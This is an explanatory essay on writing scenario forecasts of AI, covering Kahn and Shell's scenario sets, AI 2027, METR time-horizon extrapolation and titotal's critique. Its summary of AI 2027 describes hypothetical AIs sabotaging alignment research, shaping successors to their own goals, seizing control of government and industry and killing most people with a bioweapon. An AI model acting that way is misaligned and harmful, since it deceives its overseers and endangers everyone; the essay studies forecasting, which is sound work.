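# Writing scenarios to forecast AI futures, and dividing the detail between technology and society

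## What a scenario forecast is and what it is for

A scenario forecast is a dated, causally connected story of the future, written as the author's serious guess at what could happen. Military analysts and oil companies wrote similar stories long before anyone applied the method to artificial intelligence (AI). AI scenarios found a wide readership with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI systems overtake human researchers within about two years. Writing a story is only one way to forecast, and applying each method to the same question shows how they differ.

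### One question, four treatments

Suppose somebody wants to know what AI will have done to office jobs by 2030.

A forecaster who deals in probabilities first words the question so that a judge could answer it with a yes or a no. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives a usable example in the notes to its AI scenarios: AI pushes US unemployment at least five percentage points above where it would otherwise be. The forecaster then attaches a probability, say 10% by the end of 2030 (an invented figure). Good practice is to start from a base rate, meaning how often comparable things have happened before. Anyone can score the forecast once 2030 is over, but it doesn't describe which jobs go first, or why. There is also some doubt about how well the method works on AI. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, argues that many AI questions have no comparable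 past events to count. It cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus, where the crowd only narrowly beat chance. A second analysis was more favorable to Metaculus but also concluded that AI questions are harder than most.

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it forward. An analyst might plot the number of US clerical workers over time, extend the line to 2030 and read off a figure. The method is useful because anyone with the same data can repeat it. But it can forecast only what somebody has been measuring, and it relies on the assumption that the causes of the past trend will continue.

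In *AI 2027* (in the copy Manuel posted to the Effective Altruism Forum), the leading AI company releases a model in late 2026 that costs a tenth as much as its predecessor. The market for junior software engineers falls into turmoil, people who know how to manage teams of AIs do very well, and 10,000 protesters gather in Washington. By about 2029 AI has automated most of the economy, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the co-author Scott Alexander. The story contains a stark answer for 2030, but it reaches that answer through a series of causes, so a reader who doubts it can point to the step they think is wrong. Some of those steps also suit probability forecasts, which is one reason Convergence Analysis treats scenarios and forecasting as complements.

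Unlike a novel set in 2030, a scenario forecast can turn out to be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later the lead author of *AI 2027*, distinguished forecasting from fiction in *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (kokotajlod, 2021). He observed that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events follow from what came before and aren't arranged to support an argument. A scenario forecaster therefore has to accept dull or awkward developments whenever they seem likelier than dramatic ones.

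### Kahn, Wack and the habit of writing sets

Herman Kahn was a physicist and mathematician who analysed thermonuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and later founded the Hudson Institute. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) relates that the humorist Leo Rosten applied the word "scenario" to Kahn's hypothetical stories after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay".

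The classic statement of the method is Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, which Toffler (1972), in *The Futurists*, credits to Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967). For Kahn and Wiener, a scenario was a detailed, hypothetical chain of events that could plausibly end in the situation under study. They thought writing one forced analysts to work through details that abstract discussion lets them skip, and showed social, economic, psychological and military factors acting on one another at the same time. To the objection that such stories stray from reality, Kahn and Wiener replied that analysts do not use them to predict. Kahn's scenarios of nuclear war also described how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*.

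Pierre Wack, an economist at the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, took up Kahn's approach around 1970. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes two early failures. His first attempt combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, and produced four futures that did not help managers decide anything. A later set for Shell's top management covered a reasonable range of growth rates and oil prices, but it did not help them make decisions either. The planners then examined the motives of oil-producing countries. They asked what Iran would want once its reserves began to shrink, and why Saudi Arabia would pump oil to earn money it could not usefully spend.

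In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six stories in two families. In the first family, the producing countries squeeze supply around 1975, and the three stories differ in whether markets, governments or nobody copes with the result. In the second family, enough oil keeps flowing. The planners wrote that family largely to show what a manager would have to believe to carry on as before, and they nicknamed one of its stories "three miracles" after the three very unlikely events it required. The real embargo came in the autumn of 1973, but by Wack's account no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the 1972 stories. He concluded that his job was to change how managers pictured the world, which took more than a good document.

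That aim explains why Shell wrote scenarios in sets. Its managers already shared an unspoken official view that demand for oil would keep growing, and a single rival forecast would have led them to pick a side. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, point out that nobody has to be for or against a story, so people can discuss its contents safely. Shell's teams began with six or seven stories. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers then took the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the usual number was two. The planners generally avoided naming a favourite. They also avoided pairing a good future with a bad one, because they thought readers would learn nothing from the good one and refuse to consider the bad one.

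Wack's own account is less neutral. He wrote that the supply-squeeze family of scenarios emerged in 1972 as the most likely outcome, and that by 1973 his team regarded a disruption as certain and was unsure only of its timing, its size and the reactions to it. The episode that made Shell's method famous was therefore closer to a forecast than the later rule allows. That rule has still become standard. Spaniol and Rowland collected more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and concluded that scenarios exist in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another.

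### Why AI writers often offer one best guess

On 25 and 26 June 2021 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held an online workshop for writing "vignettes", short future histories of AI. Kokotajlo (2021), who organised it with Katja Grace, described the procedure in the announcement, *Vignettes workshop*: write a plausible history, let others criticise the implausible parts, revise, and repeat. *AI Vignettes Project* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists the group's aims, which included checking whether abstract beliefs about AI, especially the belief that it could cause human extinction, have any plausible concrete version. The group also wanted a collection broad enough to reduce bias in people's thinking, so to that extent the AI tradition also began by looking for a set of scenarios.

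In his own contribution, Kokotajlo instead aimed for the most realistic single trajectory he could manage, one for which he knew of no equally detailed and clearly more plausible alternative. His reasons suggest why others have followed him. Wack faced managers whose picture of the future was too firm, whereas Kokotajlo complained that serious conversation about AI stayed abstract, covering growth rates and timelines but hardly any events. A single worked example helps make that conversation more concrete. A best guess also opens its author to criticism for getting things wrong. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later held his errors against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate.

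A more mundane reason is labour. With a fixed amount of effort, a team can write one detailed scenario or several less detailed ones. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland said that moving the events of *AI 2027* by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Wack had faced the same problem in France, where giving each of four scenarios the detail of a normal company plan would have almost quadrupled the workload.

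The division is not absolute. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) replaces the dominant company in the group's earlier story, *AI 2027*, with three closely matched ones. The group has since published *AI 2040*.

### Three terms and two stories

*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. Writers who expect a short takeoff expect a feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, and those speed it up again. The *AI 2027* team measures this effect with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The takeoff in the story lasts about a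 year, but the authors thought a pace up to five times faster or slower was plausible, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system with other goals is *misaligned*. Developers can write down how they want a system to behave and train it accordingly, but they cannot yet look inside it to confirm that the training worked, so they have to infer this from its behaviour. Alignment gets harder as systems become more capable. The Centre for Future Generations counts it as solved only if a method still works when humans can no longer give the system accurate feedback.

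Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* for the vignettes workshop and published it in August 2021. It runs year by year from 2022 to 2026. In the story, the United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024, an AI beats human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and AI-generated propaganda spreads. He had intended to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or some other final outcome, but he stopped at 2026. Its reputation for accuracy later helped win an audience for the sequel.

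Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published that sequel, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable in 2025, speed up its research in 2026 and come close to fully automating coding in early 2027. China steals the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, and closes much of the gap. Later in 2027, staff find signs that the newest AI is misaligned and is sabotaging alignment research. An insider leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

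In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AIs shape their successors to their own goals, gain effective control of government and industry, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. Humanity survives, but according to Alexander, a few dozen technology magnates and US officials end up with most of the power.

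### The writer's first choice

How a scenario should be written depends heavily on whether it is meant to predict what will happen, cover a range of possibilities, recommend a course of action, or start a discussion.

A scenario meant as a prediction needs dates, quantities and a commitment to one outcome wherever events could go several ways. It should also state what kind of guess it is. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives predictive accuracy as its goal on its website, and the front page calls it a "best guess". Yet by the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the one with even odds on either side, had slipped to 2028, and other members of the team had even later medians. The year 2027 remained his mode, the single most likely year. His mode can be earlier than his median because the slow possibilities are spread over decades while the fast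 ones fall within a few years. Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which is rather different from a best guess.

Confidence also varies within the story. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to give its most likely view on large matters, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, then filled in details it knew to be improbable. He put the particular goals that the story assigns to its AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the likeliest event at every step would also make a story too uneventful to be a good forecast. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a story built that way never includes one. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴).

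A writer who wants to cover a range of futures needs a scenario set, meaning several contrasting stories with no claim that any one is the best guess. The hard part is choosing what to vary. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidate factors and kept nine, each a yes-or-no matter such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The team dropped job loss, for example, because it reasoned that unemployment largely follows from how autonomous AI systems become. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. Such pruning is unavoidable because the number of combinations grows very fast as factors are added. Convergence Analysis describes one study with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. Wack would add that the set must include the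 future its readers already expect, because people shown only unfamiliar futures reject the whole set.

A prescriptive scenario is written as a recommendation. It describes what its authors think should happen and must be plausible enough to aim for, so it has to explain who acts, in what order, and why the parties would agree. A July 2026 plan reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) is one example. Its authors want the major powers to strike a deal, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* resembles a prescription, but its authors deny that it is one. They had tried to write a good ending in which humanity did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, and Lifland said they could not make the necessary geopolitics believable, which a prescriptive writer would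 have to do.

Accuracy matters least when a scenario is meant to start a discussion. Kahn and Wiener thought even unrealistic scenarios were useful, if only because someone then has to explain what is unrealistic about them. The scenario does need specific claims that people can dispute and prose that they will read to the end. Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to that end.

The *AI 2027* team wanted to start a conversation as well as make a prediction, and the two aims conflicted. Lifland said one reason for the second ending was a worry that a single ending would make the team look more certain than they were. Looking back, he also thought they should probably have included more wild events, though he recognized that each one would almost certainly be wrong in its details and would give critics something to mock.

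## Extrapolating trends: what it gives a scenario and where it stops

AI scenario writers usually get their dates and quantities by extending a trend. They choose a measure, choose how much past data to use, fit a curve, extend it and state the error. The calculation is school algebra, but the choices before it can change the answer severalfold.

### Choosing a measure

Extrapolating a trend requires a measure that stays meaningful for years, and AI has few of them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems ace a new test soon after it appears, researchers then write a harder one, and scores on the two tests aren't comparable.

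METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, got around this by using the time a person needs for each task as the measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) combined 170 software and research tasks from three collections. The shortest take a person about a second. *The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus) describes one of the longest, writing code to match payments that arrive from different time zones in different currencies, which took human experts nearly 24 hours.

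A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR runs each model several times on every task and then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here, p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

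The horizon measures task difficulty, not the time an AI spends working, which is typically several times shorter than the human's. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model succeeds half the time on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

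Marcus considers the whole premise flawed, because the time a human needs may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a machine. METR itself calls human time a very imperfect proxy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't mean that each doubling was equally hard.

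### One year ahead, three ways

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its future value is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon today, t is the time that passes and d is the doubling time. METR prefers this exponential curve because, on data up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off would also be reasonable in principle, but its early half looks just like an exponential. Tiny differences in the data would then produce wildly different ceilings.

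In January 2026 METR (2026) published revised estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic had released in November 2025, came out at 320 minutes. METR also gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data went. Extending 320 minutes by 365 days gives three forecasts for November 2026:

| Data used | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Forecast horizon |
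|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.86 | about 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.79 | about 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.12 | about 93 hours |

The choice of window alone makes a nearly fivefold difference, and none of the three choices is a mistake. The long window includes more models, but using it means assuming that whatever drove progress in 2019 still drives it now. The short window reflects recent changes but includes few models, so one unusual release can skew the trend.

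Each forecast also has its own margin of error. METR's confidence interval for the middle doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so the forecast of 37 hours could be anywhere from 26 to 57. The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Combining the low start with the slow trend gives about 10 hours, and combining the high start with the fast trend gives about 211. These combinations are extreme, but they show that a single figure such as "37 hours" is not very informative without its margin of error.

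Doubling times also depend on the tasks. METR's older set of 170 tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so progress seemed to speed up partly because METR changed the test. Fithian's result is another reason to be cautious about the short windows. METR put the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o at about 6, so the recent trends start in the range where gains came easily. That may have made the underlying progress look faster than it was, though it can't explain gains above 30 minutes.

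### What METR measured in 2026

The starting value changed on 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An extra penalty term had made the fitted curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon fell to about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the figure from METR's data file. The three forecasts above would fall by about 8%, a small change compared with the effect of the choice of window.

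Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's corrected estimate for it was 11 hours 59 minutes. Extrapolating from the earlier 4.9 hours over the two and a half months between the releases gives roughly 6, 7 or 9 hours, depending on the doubling time, so the new model was above all three forecasts. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range includes all three forecasts. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

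The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. No task took longer than 30 hours. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of those and estimated the rest. There were gaps among the shorter tasks too. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025, the first year of *AI 2027*.

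METR also tested how far its own choices affected the result for Opus 4.6:

- Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower it by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% mark at a shorter task length.

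On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts for November 2026 are above that limit, so the tasks used to measure the trend couldn't show which forecast was right.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026, under a title that begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and adds that they are getting harder to measure. The update included far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to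 design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The small change in doubling times is reassuring for extrapolation, which relies heavily on the slope. But the analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the slope.

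### Benchmark hours and working hours

An AI with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do a day of somebody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Its human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than staff who know it. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased.

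Data from inside AI companies now allow a rough comparison between METR's time horizons and AI's performance on real research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the length of real research task AI completes 80% of the time is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was 4 hours. Estimates that extend METR's trend to later models are 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. He puts the original *AI 2027* curve more than 100 times too high.

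A fixed hundredfold gap would push back the forecast dates without overturning the forecasts. It equals about seven doublings, which take 1.7 years at the fastest of METR's three rates and 3.8 years at the slowest. The main disagreement is over whether AI is improving as fast on real work as on benchmarks. Naam says it isn't and that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's own figures make that less clear. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. That is fast improvement, but the task length at which the agents succeed half the time, around two or three hours, is still far below the 19 hours of the slowest extrapolation. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training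 runs to only 25% on those that involved writing code for running finished models. The figures cover whatever work OpenAI's researchers happened to give the agents, so they aren't a controlled test. A scenario writer who takes dates from METR's line should at least say how large a gap between benchmark and workplace performance the story assumes.

### The trends behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* team published separate forecasts to support its story, and these relied on trends to very different degrees.

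The compute forecast was the most conventional. It projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, with chips improving by a factor of 1.35 and production growing by a factor of 1.65. That comes to roughly a tenfold increase by December 2027.

The timelines forecast predicted when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The forecasters used two methods. One extrapolated METR's horizons until they reached a length the forecasters judged sufficient. The other estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, one of METR's collections of research tasks, and then added time for the remaining differences from real work, such as very large codebases and slow feedback.

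The team had no trend to extend for takeoff, because nobody has measured an AI better than the best human researchers. They estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by the research multiplier. If a step would take humans four years and AI makes research five times faster, it takes a little under ten months. Both inputs are judgements, so the story rests on measurements for its first year or two and increasingly on the team's opinions after that, although the dates look equally precise throughout.

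### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main complaint concerned the shape of the curve. An exponential has a constant doubling time, but the *AI 2027* team gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, all later doublings together fit into a limited period:

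T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes five months (a figure chosen for illustration), that happens after 50 months, whatever the starting horizon.

This makes the forecast oddly insensitive to what AI can do now. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. On the superexponential curve, reaching that takes about 31 months from a horizon of 15 minutes, and about 43 months from one second, which is 900 times shorter. On an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling time, the two starting points would take about 47 and 96 months. Most of the superexponential forecast comes from the first doubling time and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

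titotal also argued that the team's reasons for expecting acceleration did not single out this particular curve, that running the curve backwards gave a poor match to METR's older measurements, and that several other curves fitted the same data and led to very different dates. METR's finding that an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola supports the point about past data. A further complaint concerned presentation. The team had circulated a graph that set METR's measurements beside an accelerating curve, but the curve on the graph was not the one in the model, and it made the match with past data look better than it was.

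Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, acknowledged that the graph was wrong and that there were other errors, and he revised the model. But he and his colleagues still defended the idea of acceleration. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if one ever arrives, the curve must bend upward at some point. They also thought that an AI able to handle a one-month project might need few new skills for a two-month one, while going from one minute to two could require many.

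The argument about an infinite horizon is sound, but it doesn't establish when the trend begins to bend upward. The trend could stay exponential for another ten years first. METR later reported shorter doubling times for more recent windows, which is some evidence that the bend had begun, but the change of tasks and the wide intervals weaken that evidence. titotal's point about sensitivity holds either way.

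They also disagreed about what such a model is good for. titotal didn't object to people building rough models, only to people making major life decisions because of them. The team replied that anyone planning around AI already relies on some guess about timing, and that an explicit model at least lets critics find its mistakes. The exchange is decent evidence for that reply, since an outsider could rerun the calculation and find an error. But that doesn't excuse a graph that most readers couldn't check.

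### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old calculations with the AI Futures Model, which covers timelines and takeoff in a single simulation. In the model, computing power and research labour, both human and AI, produce better software, which adds to the supply of AI labour. The simulation runs from the automation of coding, through the automation of *research taste* (skill at choosing which experiments to run), to superintelligence.

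METR's horizons still help set the date at which AI automates coding. Witkin quotes the team calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Even so, the new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before that point. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that a METR researcher has since published a simplified version of the model.

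By November 2026 Kokotajlo had moved back towards the original date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him saying that it now seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". These shifts show that building causes into a trend brings back the disputes about assumptions that simply extending a line seems to avoid. They don't discredit the model, because forecasters ought to respond to evidence.

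### What a line leaves for the writer

Events can quickly contradict a simple trend extrapolation, which is an advantage. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, used the trend to forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By 5 March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. Because she had given numbers and a range, she could say within two months how she had been wrong.

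A trend line is also hard to adjust to suit a plot without readers noticing. An author who wants an early climax can pick the 88.6-day doubling time, but readers can see that choice and substitute 196.5 days. They have no such simple way to correct a chapter about how a president reacts to a leaked memo.

A trend line doesn't show what caused the trend. In November 2026 METR completed an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. The company's scores on its own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to help from AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain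 much of it. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Both explanations fit the same steep line, but they lead to different scenarios. If AI is causing the progress, better models may speed it up further, but if growing investment is causing it, progress slows when investors stop increasing their spending. A scenario writer has to choose one explanation or combine them, and then describe what people would see along the way.

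Past data can also show no sign of a coming jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Based on data up to April 2026, the forecasters' median prediction was that the time horizon on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure.

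A trend reflects people's decisions only after those decisions have changed the data. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in AI development. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. A forecaster can draw a flatter line for a slowdown, but can't tell from past measurements whether the companies will keep to the slowdown or what a government would do if they didn't.

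A 37-hour horizon also doesn't show what people will do with the system. It isn't enough for an office manager to decide whether to hire fewer clerks, or for a clerk to decide whether to retrain. Trends in adoption by firms are more relevant to those questions, but they need different data and may move at a different speed. A writer who extends only METR's trend line can date advances in AI but will need other sources to date changes in society.

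## Writing the story period by period

A scenario writer can get some dates and quantities from a trend, but still has to decide what people do about them. Writers usually work forward a year at a time, treating each year as having happened before they write the next.

### The basic procedure

Kokotajlo wrote both *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027* period by period. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he starts in the present, makes a best guess about the near future even if he has to invent a good deal, and then builds the next year's guess on it.

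The question about office jobs in 2030 can again serve as an example, with invented events. The writer begins with today's facts, such as how capable AI agents are, how many firms use them and which laws are pending. For 2027, the writer extends the trends and asks how each important group would respond. If the most likely response is that insurance companies stop hiring junior claims clerks, the writer treats that as fact in the rest of the story, even if it was only slightly more likely than the alternatives. For 2028, the writer asks what insurers do when they have no juniors to promote, and what happens at the colleges that used to train clerks. These questions are much narrower than the original one, and someone who knows the insurance business could try to answer them.

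A writer should go back and change 2027 only if its events turn out to make 2028 impossible. The periods don't have to be equal in length. A year is short enough while AI improves gradually, but a takeoff that lasts only a year needs steps of about a month so that people in the story have a chance to react.

A group can do a shorter version in an afternoon. Everyone writes for three hours from the same starting date, then the group spends an hour comparing the stories to find where they diverge. If two stories with opposite endings agree until the middle of 2028, the writers can debate what happens then instead of arguing about the endings.

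The organiser needs to insist on dates. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo recalled that participants in the 2021 vignettes workshop understood the task very differently. Some wrote dated timelines, as he did, but many others wrote ordinary fiction, such as a story about a day in 2035 with a character and her AI husband. A story like that skips the years before 2035, so readers can't tell when its events diverge from those in the other stories.

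More ambitious scenarios take much more work. Kokotajlo thinks he wrote the first version of *What 2026 Looks Like* in a couple of hours at the workshop, then spent roughly two months on it at half time. He estimates that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, at least thirty times as much labour.

### How the team made *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, as he told Filan, the host of AXRP. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024. All three worked on every part of the story, while Romeo Dean, working mostly part-time, forecast computing power and security. Many features of the first version survived, but Kokotajlo says the draft that became the published text dates from December 2024.

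The team wrote the end of 2024 first, then 2025, then 2026. Political events were hard to write from the start. The first draft seemed to need a winner for the 2024 US presidential election, until the authors realised that the election would be over before they published. An earlier draft also had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, becoming law, but it didn't, and the published story contains essentially no meaningful regulation of AI. For the 2028 election, the authors asked congressional staffers and people at Washington think tanks, found that nobody knew, and wrote in a victory for Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo told Sun that they weren't even confident Vance would run. If later events depend on who is president, the method requires a winner for 2028, so a writer may have to make a very weak guess a fact of the story.

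At the end of December 2024 the team sent the draft out for its largest round of comments, and more than 100 people responded. Hundreds of people reviewed the work over the whole project, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Those who agreed to be named include Gary Marcus, who has criticized METR's time horizons. The team then spent a couple of months working through the comments and building the website.

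During those months Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make people want to read it. The others had already decided what happens, and Kokotajlo said those events remained their best guess. Separating the forecasting from the writing is sensible, because someone responsible for both will be tempted to choose events that make good scenes.

### Tabletop exercises

When the story reached 2027, the team stopped writing and held tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. The team's version takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the story, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights.

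The team chose April 2027 because it was the last point at which the story felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. They thought governments were unlikely to intervene heavily before AI could automate research engineering, and that no company would soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that date, however, major governments would consider extreme measures and would have many to choose from.

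Role-play helps because each player pursues the goals of one actor. An author working alone can have the Chinese government wait while an American company sorts out its safety problems, but a player running that government probably won't. *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen role-play exercises with hundreds of participants. Its writers considered turning one exercise directly into the story, but instead wrote their own version and borrowed ideas from several. The group has now run over 30 exercises.

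The games are less useful as evidence about what will happen. All of them included cyberattacks, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalated to a world war. Most ended with superintelligence. But starting a game with a superhuman coder assumes the step that many sceptics doubt, so the ending is weak evidence of how likely superintelligence is. The participants have included researchers from AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists, and a game's portrayal of Chinese politics can only be as realistic as its players' understanding of it.

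### Questions that only come up in the writing

Kokotajlo has given three examples of ideas that he owes to writing scenarios.

The first comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*. By the later years of the story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, and it occurred to Kokotajlo that users would ask the chatbots what they felt and thought. He guessed that companies might train the chatbots to answer with an approved line, which would make them boring, and that users would then demand more personality. He told Collier that he thought of these questions only when he got to that part of the story. He could have used a curve of chatbot use to estimate how many people would be talking to chatbots, but not to predict what they would talk about.

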